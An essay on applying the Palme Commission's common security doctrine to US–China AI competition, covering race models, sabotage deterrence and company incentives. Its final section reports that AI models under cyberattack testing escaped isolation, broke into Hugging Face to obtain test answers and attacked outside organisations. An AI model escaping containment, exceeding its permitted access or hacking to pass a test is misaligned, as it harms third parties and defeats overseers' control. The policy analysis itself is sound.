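# Common security and AI: the problem of private developers and large economic gains

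## What common security claims and what it assumes

Common security is the doctrine that a state cannot make itself secure against a rival by its own arms and must seek security together with that rival. An international panel, the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, set it out in 1982, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with nuclear weapons. Most writers call the panel the Palme Commission, after its chairman, Olof Palme, a former prime minister of Sweden. Its report appeared in English as *Common Security*, and the United Nations circulated a French text, *Sécurité collective* (1983).

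Rival states may also come to fear each other's artificial intelligence (AI), and common security is an obvious doctrine to try because it was written for that kind of fear. But nuclear arsenals belonged to governments, cost a great deal and earned nothing, whereas companies build most AI, and both they and their governments expect to gain money and military strength from it. How much these differences matter depends on the Commission's assumptions, some of which it did not state. Few writers on AI use the term common security. Most discuss the same questions under arms control, cooperation or international governance.

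### The Commission and its six principles

The Commission began work in September 1980, when arms negotiations between the superpowers had stopped and both sides had new weapons on the way. It adopted its report on 25 April 1982, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's book *Policies for Common Security* (1985). The UN text lists seventeen members, including Georgi Arbatov of the Soviet Union, former US secretary of state Cyrus Vance, Egon Bahr of West Germany, Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway and Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria.

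Palme (1982) presented the findings to the UN General Assembly that June in *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*. He said that political and ideological opponents "can survive only together." He also said that five members had led states or governments, five more had been cabinet ministers and some had long diplomatic careers, but he mentioned nobody from industry. The members sat in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments.

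The Commission asked all states to follow six principles:

1. Every nation has a legitimate right to security.
2. Military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes between nations, though states keep the right to defend themselves.
3. National policies need restraint, which means deciding not to build or use a capability that one could build or use.
4. Military superiority does not bring security. Rivals should accept rough parity, which need not mean identical forces.
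5. Common security requires cuts in the number of weapons and limits on their quality.
6. Negotiators should keep arms talks separate from other political quarrels. Palme's reason was that such talks need continuity and are not a reward for an adversary's good behaviour.

The principles on restraint and superiority address what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. In the Palme Commission's account, a state enlarges its arsenal, and its rival sees this as a sign of intent and worries that the stronger side will be tempted to use its advantage. The rival then arms to match or overtake it, and political tension rises. In the extreme case, one side concludes that war is coming anyway, that the balance will only get worse for it, and that it should strike first.

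Rough equality does not stop this. The Commission observed that the two superpowers introduced new generations of weapons in different years, so each could pick a year in which the other seemed to be pulling ahead. In Europe, the ratio of conventional forces had barely changed in two decades, but the two alliances could now cause much more destruction. SIPRI concluded that a country's security also depends on how potential adversaries act and react, so no country can obtain it in the long run by deciding alone what forces to deploy.

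### Common security and collective security

The UN's French translators mostly rendered "common security" as "sécurité collective", which invites confusion with collective security. The French edition of a later report, the Olof Palme International Center's *Sécurité commune 2022* (2022), uses the literal translation. Collective security is an arrangement in which states promise to act jointly against any state that attacks another. The UN Charter provides for this through sanctions and, in the last resort, force. Collective security needs an identifiable aggressor and a coalition strong enough to punish it. Common security concerns rivals so heavily armed that no coalition could punish one of them without starting the war everybody wants to avoid. The Commission on Global Governance, another international panel, also treated the two concepts as separate, in a chapter available as GDRC's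 *Promoting Security*.

The Palme Commission also wanted some collective security, so translation alone doesn't explain the confusion between common and collective security. It proposed a limited scheme for border conflicts in the Third World. The UN Secretary-General would send a fact-finding mission and then, with the Security Council's approval, military observers. If the danger persisted, the Council would send a UN force to the threatened country before fighting began. The Council's permanent members would agree in advance to support such steps, or at least, as far as possible, not to vote against them. Palme called this "a first step towards collective security". For the confrontation between the superpowers, the Commission relied on negotiation and parity.

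### Four premises

The Commission did not number the steps of its argument, but the argument needs four premises:

1. Mutual ruin: nuclear war would ruin both sides.
2. No escape: neither a defence nor any number of extra weapons removes that vulnerability.
3. Government control: the governments at the negotiating table control the weapons.
4. Cheap restraint: holding back costs little, or even saves money.

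The core of common security is the assumption that war would ruin both sides and that neither can build anything to prevent this. Each state's survival then depends on its rival's decisions, so each has a selfish reason to care whether the other feels safe. The doctrine also assumes that governments are in control and that restraint requires little sacrifice, which makes them able and willing to act on that reason.

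The members spent much of their time on how a nuclear war would ruin both sides. They met military experts from East and West, consulted doctors and travelled to Hiroshima to hear survivors. The Commission argued that believing a nuclear war could stay limited, as some strategists of the period did, required "incredible assumptions about the rationality of decision makers" under pressure, and about the survival of command systems and social order. Even a few hundred of the thousands of weapons available, if used in Europe, would probably kill millions of people at once. Governments later adopted the same position, at least in words. The Olof Palme International Center's *Common Security 2022* (2022), a successor report, cites Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won, and its repetition in January 2022 by the leaders of the Security Council's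 five permanent members.

The assumption of no escape is a claim about technology. The Palme Commission held that no effective defence against nuclear missiles existed and that engineers were unlikely to produce one in the foreseeable future. Building more warheads did not help, and the Commission scorned a race in which the contestants measured their strength by the capacity to destroy 16,000 towns instead of 13,000. But the claim could become false. Both superpowers respected a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but both kept researching them. A state that expected to have an effective defence one day would have had less reason to bargain.

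Government control of weapons seemed too obvious in 1982 to need much defence. The United States and the Soviet Union held more than 95 per cent of all nuclear weapons. Modern arsenals were so expensive and difficult to build that few other states had them, and those that did were far behind. Private companies did make weapons in the West, but the Commission's economists described a market with a single buyer and a small number of sellers, in industries that depended largely on state orders, so a government that wanted fewer missiles could stop buying them.

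The Commission thought industry played an active part in the arms buildup. It quoted the British scientific adviser Solly Zuckerman, who believed that ideas for new weapons began with scientists and engineers rather than the military. It also quoted the American economist Arthur Burns, who said in 1968 that the growth of military spending had become largely self-sustaining because firms, researchers and ordinary citizens all had an interest in it. In this picture, private interests lobby the government for more weapons, but they do not own the weapons and cannot keep building them once the government decides to stop.

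Even governments had trouble controlling the early stages of military research. The Commission saw few points at which states could agree to stop and also verify that the others had stopped. It found one clear exception, field tests of prototypes, and pointed to agreements that already restricted them, including the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty.

### The burden of arms

The Palme Commission supported the idea that restraint costs little with a chapter on the economic and social effects of military spending. The world then spent about $650 billion a year on its armed forces, which was more than a twentieth of all national income and more than the total income of the 1.5 billion people in the fifty poorest countries. The Commission argued that the more a country builds up arms to protect itself against outside threats, the more it exposes itself to economic stagnation and social breakdown at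 home. Besides money, armies took engineers, raw materials and research capacity that civilian industry needed.

One American study estimated that an extra billion dollars of defence spending in 1975 created 76,000 jobs, while the same sum would have created 80,000 in local health services or 104,000 in local education. Econometric work on 69 countries in the 1950s and 1960s found that when military spending rose by one percentage point of national output, investment fell by 0.23 points and agriculture by 0.18. The Commission also compared a few rich countries and found that heavy spenders such as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had done badly in the 1970s, while Japan, Canada and Austria had spent little and kept growing. This comparison is weak, as the Commission partly admitted, because growth has many causes.

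It conceded that military research had helped advance nuclear power, aviation and electronics since 1945, and that arms sales plainly benefited the countries selling them. Developed countries' net arms exports to the rest of the world rose from $6.3 billion in 1970 to more than $16 billion a year by the end of the decade, at constant prices. It also acknowledged that American aid during the arms race had helped the economies of Taiwan and South Korea grow.

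The Commission answered that a government would get more by paying for civilian research directly. Its best example was electronics, where the most spectacular products of American military research had come from Japan, which spent less than a hundredth as much on military research as the United States. It concluded that only security, not economic by-products, could justify military spending.

The argument for common security is strong where the weapon and the useful product are different things, because a government can cut one and fund the other, for example by moving money from missiles to hospitals. The argument is much weaker for a technology whose military and commercial value come from the same work.

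The economic argument also has an internal gap, because the large savings came from cutting both nuclear and conventional forces, and nuclear restraint alone might have saved rather little. By the Commission's figures, nuclear forces took less than a fifth of military budgets in the nuclear-armed states, so most of the burden it described came from tanks, aircraft and soldiers. Governments had originally defended nuclear weapons as a way to save money by replacing fifty men in uniform with one laboratory worker. NATO had brought them into Europe to make up for what it saw as weaker conventional forces, and Palme accepted that removing them required an agreement on conventional parity first.

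### Nuclear technology did have a civilian payoff

Nuclear power is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Reactors generate electricity, and the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that prepare fuel for reactors and deal with it after use, can also yield material for bombs. The common claim that restraint was easy because nuclear technology had no civilian benefits is therefore a simplification, since only warheads lack a civilian use.

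The Palme Commission worried that the skills countries had developed for legitimate peaceful uses of nuclear technology would also help them build a weapon sooner. It estimated that perhaps eight countries, which had built up industries and research centres, were near the nuclear threshold. India had carried out a nuclear explosion in 1974 and presented it as peaceful.

The Commission asked for international control of the most sensitive stages of the fuel cycle, without asking such countries to give up nuclear power. It proposed international fuel banks, a common plan for storing plutonium and international management of spent-fuel sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose safeguards inspectors already checked civilian plants, would arrange these measures, and suppliers and buyers of fuel would negotiate in one of its committees. The Commission tied the scheme to the Non-Proliferation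 Treaty's promise of fair cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy, a bargain with roots in the American Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s.

It took a similar position on molecular biology. It had seen no sign of military use, and it called for a convention against secret military applications and experiments, not against the science.

So the four premises describe the Commission's case about arsenals. Its case about civilian technology was already different, because restraint there required states to accept outside management of a profitable industry. The Commission expected them to accept this because they would keep the electricity. These proposals are only a small part of its programme, and it analysed their economics far less thoroughly than those of military budgets.

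### The 2022 report on AI and companies

Forty years later, the Olof Palme International Center, the International Peace Bureau and the International Trade Union Confederation revisited the doctrine. They judged the original Commission "almost entirely focussed on nation states" and attributed this to the dominance of two superpowers at the time. They thought governments had mostly ignored the Commission's recommendations, although Gorbachev had cited the idea of common security in 1986.

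*Common Security 2022* sets out six principles of its own, beginning with the security of people instead of nations. The sixth extends regulation, international law and "responsible governance" to new military technologies in cyberspace, outer space and AI. Its recommendations to ban autonomous weapons and automated command of nuclear weapons follow from this principle. It argues that nobody can rely on algorithms to pick lawful targets, and that faster systems leave people less time to recognise a false alarm.

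In a different part of the document, the three organisations wrote that the corporate sector has a responsibility to respect human rights and "to contribute to human security", citing the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. They also wanted a binding treaty that would make companies check for human rights abuses throughout their supply chains.

Neither addition changes the premise of government control much. AI appears as a weapon or a component of one, which governments buy and can agree to ban. The duties of companies concern human rights and are not connected to decisions about which AI systems to build. A frontier developer, meaning a company or laboratory that trains the most capable AI models of its time, could accept all these rules and still train any civilian model it wanted.

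## The objection that economic and military gains make restraint irrational

According to this objection, the Palme Commission's assumption that governments lose little by restraint fails for AI. Cancelling a missile in 1982 saved a government money, but holding back on AI may mean losing income, new medicines and military strength, and the loss is greater if a rival goes ahead. Governments would therefore lose one of their main reasons for wanting an agreement on mutual restraint.

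American officials made versions of this argument in 2026. In June David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", said that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China and warned that overregulation could lose it that lead (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China, as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Two days earlier President Trump had said that the United States was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way. Trump also likened AI's critics to "very negative forces" who bring up scenarios that will not happen (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

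### What a state would give up

Most of the very large sums that people quote are forecasts. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that AI could be worth between $17.1 trillion and $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. It also cites a projection of $200 billion a year in private investment. Both figures date from 2023, and neither measures revenue or growth that AI has already produced. The first estimate covers AI in general, so a state that stopped training more capable models could still gain part of that value by using the models it already had.

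AI's medical benefits are also mostly still expected, but the moral argument against restraint rests on them. The Palme Commission could say that missiles took money from hospitals. But if AI speeds up medical research, restraint would delay treatments, and some patients would die waiting for them.

The measured gains are narrower. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer of the Claude models, reports one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model, which can find weaknesses in software and link them together without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix almost twenty times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. An attacker who had such a model first could have exploited those bugs.

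Anthropic also reports that the Chinese army buys commercial AI, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. These purchases don't show how well the models work in combat, and the report comes from one of DeepSeek's competitors.

The Commission's advice to fund civilian research directly is hard to follow for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025) that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. To check that a state had given up military uses but kept civilian ones, inspectors would have to look into its military and economic secrets.

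In its strongest form, the objection is that a state that exercises restraint gives up the benefits of AI and becomes weaker relative to any rival that does not do the same. Some officials accept the danger of proceeding without restraint. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

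### How large the gains must be

Whether restraint is irrational depends on how the gains compare with the dangers. A small game with invented numbers makes the comparison explicit. Two states each choose to restrain or to advance, and these rules fix what they get:

- Advancing brings a state a gain of b, which is negative if AI costs more than it earns.
- A state that advances alone also gains a lead worth 16, and its rival loses 16.
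- A catastrophe costs each state 100. Its probability is 0.2 if one state advances and 0.3 if both do.
- If both restrain, each gets 0.

A state that advances alone therefore expects b + 16 − 20, or b − 4, and the other expects −16 − 20, or −36. If both advance, neither has a lead and each expects b − 30.

| Gain b | Both restrain | Advance alone | Restrain alone | Both advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
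| −5 | 0 | −9 | −36 | −35 |
| 15 | 0 | 11 | −36 | −15 |
| 40 | 0 | 36 | −36 | 10 |

When b is −5, AI is like the arsenals of 1982, a burden that states bear only to gain an advantage. A state that trusts its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, since 0 is better than −9. But a state that expects its rival to advance should also advance, since −35 is slightly better than −36. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is stable if each side trusts the other, but a race is stable too. Common security suits this situation well because both sides want the same outcome and need reassurance. Verification, or checking that others keep an agreement, can provide it.

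With b at 15, reassurance is no longer enough. A state that is certain of its rival's restraint still earns 11 by advancing, and a state that expects a race also prefers to advance. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states advance and end at −15, although both would prefer the 0 they would get from mutual restraint. The doctrine is still right that each state's safety depends on the other, but its usual remedy fails because it addresses mistrust, and the problem here is the temptation to advance. Both states would still gain from an agreement, but it would need penalties for breaking it or rewards for keeping it that outweigh the 11 a state earns by advancing alone.

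Once b passes 30, both states prefer the race to mutual restraint, even after counting a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. They would reject a perfectly enforceable treaty. Common security would not benefit them unless they changed their minds about the danger or the gain.

The other turning points are −6, below which a state restrains whatever its rival does, and 4, above which trusted restraint breaks down. The objection therefore holds if the gain is just large enough to cover the difference between the risk a lone advancer creates and the lead it wins, even if the gain is not worth trillions of dollars.

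Beliefs about danger matter as much as the size of the gain. If governments put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 0.03 instead of 0.3, they prefer the race at any gain above 3. An official who thinks the critics' scenarios will not happen can reject restraint without believing the largest economic forecasts.

Some writers go further and argue that states will race even when catastrophe is likely. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which the United States and China both know that the technology is unsafe but fear losing the race more. Both race because the winner would get all the gains but share the risk with the whole world.

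The argument is partly right. A state that is certain its rival will advance should count only the extra risk that its own advance adds. In the game, that extra risk is 10 percentage points, and it would still be 10 if the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.9. But at those probabilities and b = 15, advancing alone yields −49, so a state that trusted its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too. A very high shared risk therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt, and the essay's conclusion follows only for states that already expect each other to advance.

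The game is crude because it treats AI as one thing that a state either builds or does not build. A state that limited only the most dangerous systems might give up much less than b.

### RAND's model of the race

Abraham and colleagues built a more careful model of the same problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economically or militarily important tasks. In the model, two identical countries simultaneously choose either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to reducing risk. They have the same information and the same view of the dangers, and exactly one of them is certain to develop AGI.

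The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because AGI spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below one half, to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents misuse, loss of control over the AI or war between great powers.

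When both keep to the baseline pace, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating therefore pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With illustrative values of A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by 0.2 × 60, or 12. If the shared cost is below 12, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is above 12, they are in what the RAND report calls a coordination game, where joint caution and joint acceleration are both stable, but both countries do better under joint caution.

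Acceleration is always a stable outcome in this model. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will incur c anyway, so it may as well improve its chance of being first. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even countries that agree about the danger need ways to verify each other's pace.

The model's most important assumption for the objection about economic gains is that AGI arrives whatever the countries do. Countries still get AGI if they are cautious, so joint caution gives up nothing, and no value of A could make both countries prefer a race. The model therefore supports the claim that a first-mover advantage can keep countries from being cautious, but it can't be used to test the stronger claim that the benefits of AI are too large to give up.

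A second version of the model brings in some of those benefits. The countries now choose again in every round, and with probability p a round ends without AGI. In that case each country collects an interim return from the AI it has so far. Call this C if both are cautious, D if both accelerate and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country fixes its pace in advance, joint caution is stable when

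((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

If AGI is far off, p is close to 1, so the left side shrinks towards zero and the decision depends on the interim returns. Countries stay cautious if caution earns more in the interim than accelerating alone. Each country can also threaten to accelerate forever if the other breaks the agreement. When p is close enough to 1, that threat works as long as C is larger than D, meaning that two cautious countries earn more than two racing ones.

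The economic objection denies this. If faster development brings better products and more customers every year, F exceeds C, and D may exceed C too. The RAND report does not estimate these returns, but it gives reasons why they might favour caution. For example, accidents could cause a public backlash and stall development. The report also acknowledges that a country might do better by coming second and learning from the leader, which would make this a different game.

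Another assumption is that governments direct the pace of their companies. The model leaves out what firms do for their own reasons.

### Distillation and the line between trade and security

Abraham and colleagues expect some of the gains to spread to the country that comes second. The United States and China now quarrel over how those gains spread. One way is distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers so that it produces similar ones. The developer gets some of the benefit of the rival's research without doing that research.

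According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has documented campaigns by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, that involved more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson add that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT, a product of the American company OpenAI.

This could have remained a commercial complaint about customers who break the rules and copy the product. AI companies commonly copy one another. OpenAI built on an architecture that Google had published, and DeepSeek built smaller models on Llama, which the American company Meta had released openly. Meta, in turn, reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods.

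Anthropic calls the Chinese campaigns "distillation attacks" and says that they and evasion of chip export controls are the two main ways Chinese developers keep up. It argues that copied abilities strengthen a rival military, because the Chinese army buys commercial models, and that the US government should stop the copying. It says many people in Congress and the Trump administration have championed the same cause. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in stopping the copying, but that doesn't make the military argument wrong, because the same answers that help a competitor sell a cheaper model can help an army write attack software.

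The Chinese experts Qi interviewed said that Americans who wanted to slow AI down and Americans who opposed any pause were both trying to contain China and preserve American technological dominance.

The Palme Commission wanted to keep arms talks separate from other disputes, which is hard with AI because the trade and arms disputes concern the same models and companies. Pursuing profit also works against gaining a military lead, because a company that sells access to its model gives every customer a chance to learn from it.

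### Keeping a lead

People who think restraint is irrational still need a policy for dealing with a rival, and Anthropic's is for the United States and its allies to stay well ahead of China. It wants them to tighten controls on chip exports, prevent distillation and adopt AI faster, and it thinks they could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that an authoritarian government with the best AI would use it for repression and military advantage, and that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they will go best if the United States has a large advantage.

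The strategy depends mainly on chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that, with stronger controls, the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic expects the advantage to grow because more computing power lets researchers run more experiments, which lead to better methods.

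Critics reply that leads in AI do not last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Arbel and Tokson cite o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released a model of the same kind.

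Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that make advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and practical knowledge that outsiders cannot easily copy. A lead in chips depends on the same things, so the concession helps Anthropic's case more than they allow. But the chip lead has not yet produced a long lead in models, since Chinese developers were still only months behind in 2026 after several years of export controls. Anthropic blames distillation and loopholes in the controls, an explanation that will remain untested unless governments stop both.

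It is also unclear what a lead would achieve. Arbel and Tokson point out that the contest has no end point, so one side could win for good only by conquering or permanently disabling the other. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* likewise judges that neither side will probably gain a lead large enough for hegemony.

The usual answer is that AI will soon do AI research, and that a country a few months ahead could then improve its systems so quickly that its rival would never catch up. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns to research usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would still limit progress.

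Even a very long lead might not remove the danger of mutual ruin. James Fearon, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not give any state a reliable first strike or a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such an attack in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its command systems off any network. If he is right, the leading state gets richer and stronger but stays as vulnerable as the Palme Commission said it was.

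These doubts affect the result of the game above, where restraint collapsed at b = 15 because a lone advancer gained a lead worth 16. If leads disappear quickly or have little effect on outcomes, and this one is worth less than 5, the payoff from advancing alone is negative and trusted restraint becomes stable again, even though the economic gain is unchanged. Anyone arguing for racing therefore has to show that a lead is valuable as well as that AI is, and the evidence that leads last is weaker than the evidence that AI products are useful.

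Wanting a lead doesn't by itself rule out safety rules either. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates have proposed would set America back perhaps 1 or 2 per cent in the race. The figure is a blogger's rough guess, and it doesn't cover a pause in AI development. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, proposes measuring success by AI's gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On that measure, a slower country that handles failures well could outperform a faster one.

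Common security asks rivals to accept rough parity, and its main difficulty is how the side that is behind sees the other's lead. Anthropic expects its advantage to make China more willing to bargain, but China could also decide to catch up first and talk later. The side that is behind can also easily read a proposal for restraint from the leader as an attempt to stay ahead. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down for the sake of safety, and Qi's article presented even this as a way of protecting the American lead.

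### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A different strategy is to make rushing to build superintelligence unrewarding, on the assumption that rivals will not hold back out of trust. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the system and endanger everybody. Other powers would see either prospect as a threat to their survival and would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If each state expects this, none makes the attempt. The paper says that it does not advocate attacks but describes a situation that may soon exist between major powers, and it recommends ways to make that situation more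 stable.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it involves threats to stop a project before it is completed, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on threats of revenge after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

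MAIM partly rebuilds the conditions that common security needs. The Palme Commission took mutual vulnerability as a fact, whereas under MAIM states would preserve it on purpose. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists ways a government could do this, including building data centres far from cities and military sites and not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. The lead strategy instead calls for strong cybersecurity, because it depends on stopping rivals from stealing or copying models. A secure two-year American lead is also close to what MAIM's proponents expect China to attack.

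Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, offer the fullest criticism. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a state could advance without ever giving its rival a clear moment to act. Hidden or scattered data centres might make progress hard to see. An attack might fail, and destroyed facilities can be rebuilt. A state might also be too afraid of retaliation to attack, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

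Hendrycks and Khoja offer a red line, the point at which a state has a large number of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. They expect getting from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for the state's rivals to respond. They add that deterrence can work without exact lines. For example, no state has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, although nobody knows exactly what would bring a nuclear response.

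The reply about red lines is reasonable, but it leaves open how states would observe each other's progress. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, treats rivals' ability to monitor some stage of progress and stop it in time as a key assumption. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the same concern. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute the problem to the race itself, which would be just as hard to observe without MAIM. They want states to add inspections and other verification over time.

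Three RAND researchers, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raised a more basic doubt. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. The worked game partly supports this. At b = 15, a lone advancer gets 11 if its project survives and 0 if the project fails early, the same as if it had restrained. The threat therefore deters only if sabotage also destroys something else of value. If sabotage works nine times in ten, an additional loss of a little over 1.2 is enough, but if it works half the time, the loss must exceed 11. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

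In the game, carrying out the threat of sabotage could also be rational. A state left behind by its rival expects a payoff of −36. If sabotage were certain to work, that state would accept up to a 36 per cent risk of a war with a payoff of −100. Real governments may not reason like this, and their estimates could be badly wrong in a crisis.

Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader. He put the chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all power at 70 per cent. If China did expect this, he thought it 60 per cent likely to delay American development by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he thought the United States 60 per cent likely to back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, but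 they show that a strategy can fail fairly often even when each step is more likely than not.

Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons weakens the first of those steps, because a China with a secure arsenal would have less reason to fear domination. Karl Mueller answers in the same collection that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, so a false belief that a rival is about to disarm them could still start a war.

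The disagreement over protecting data centres is harder to settle. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protection that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want nearly the opposite, a more resilient AI industry, partly to deter attacks on it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours resilience, but combines it with mutual restraint and assurances in place of threats of preventive war. The combination matters because outsiders can't tell whether the owner of a well-protected data centre fears an attack or is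 preparing a bid for dominance.

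## The objection that governments cannot commit private companies

The Palme Commission's premise of government control is harder to defend for AI. A government could stop an arms maker by cancelling its orders, but frontier developers have millions of private customers. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison drew a similar contrast between AI and nuclear weapons in 2023. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies may give too little weight to national interests.

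If that is right, two governments could both want restraint, trust each other and sign an agreement, and their companies could still wreck it.

### A company's interest and its state's

The game in the previous section treated each state as a single decision-maker. If the gain is 3 and the lead and risk are unchanged, a state that advances alone expects 3 + 16 − 20 = −1, which is less than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint. A state that trusts its rival to hold back will therefore hold back too.

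If a company makes the decision instead, it keeps the 3 as profit but gains nothing from the lead, because the military and political advantage goes to the state. In a catastrophe, its owners can lose only what they invested, say 10. With a 0.2 chance of catastrophe, the company's expected payoff is 3 − (0.2 × 10) = 1, so it advances.

That single point of profit can leave both governments with −27 instead of the 0 they wanted. If the rival state sees the company's advance coming, it does better to advance too and take −27 than to hold back and expect −36.

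A company stops when its expected liability is at least as large as its profit. Here liability of 15 or more removes the profit of 3, since 0.2 × 15 is 3. In practice 15 may not be enough. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 would stop only if it faced liability of 150, which is more than the damage. And a company with assets of 10 can't pay 15 even if a court orders it to, so the law would also have to require it to carry insurance or set money aside.

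Licensing, which bars a company from training or selling a model without a regulator's permission, avoids some of these difficulties. The regulator decides before any harm occurs, uses its own estimate of the danger, and can refuse a company that could never pay for an accident. Licensing still needs penalties strong enough to deter companies. But a treaty between governments does not by itself change a company's incentives, so any agreement on restraint has to include licensing, liability or another measure that does.

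### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an American company caused harm of this kind by accident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in what it thought was an isolated environment and with some safeguards switched off. The models got out and, to find the answers to the test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for users around the world. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that apparently no human had told them to do this. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

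Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police without knowing who the attacker was. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, the Chinese government would have seen an attack from American computers and had no way to tell during those days that the US government was not involved. The security dilemma usually starts with steps that a government chose to take, but in this case a government could alarm its rival without having done anything.

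The victim's government may also find nobody to hold responsible. GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments* describes how small states, which run no such tests, can still be harmed by a failure outside their jurisdiction. Rules on cross-border liability for autonomous systems are fragmented, and courts have hardly tested them.

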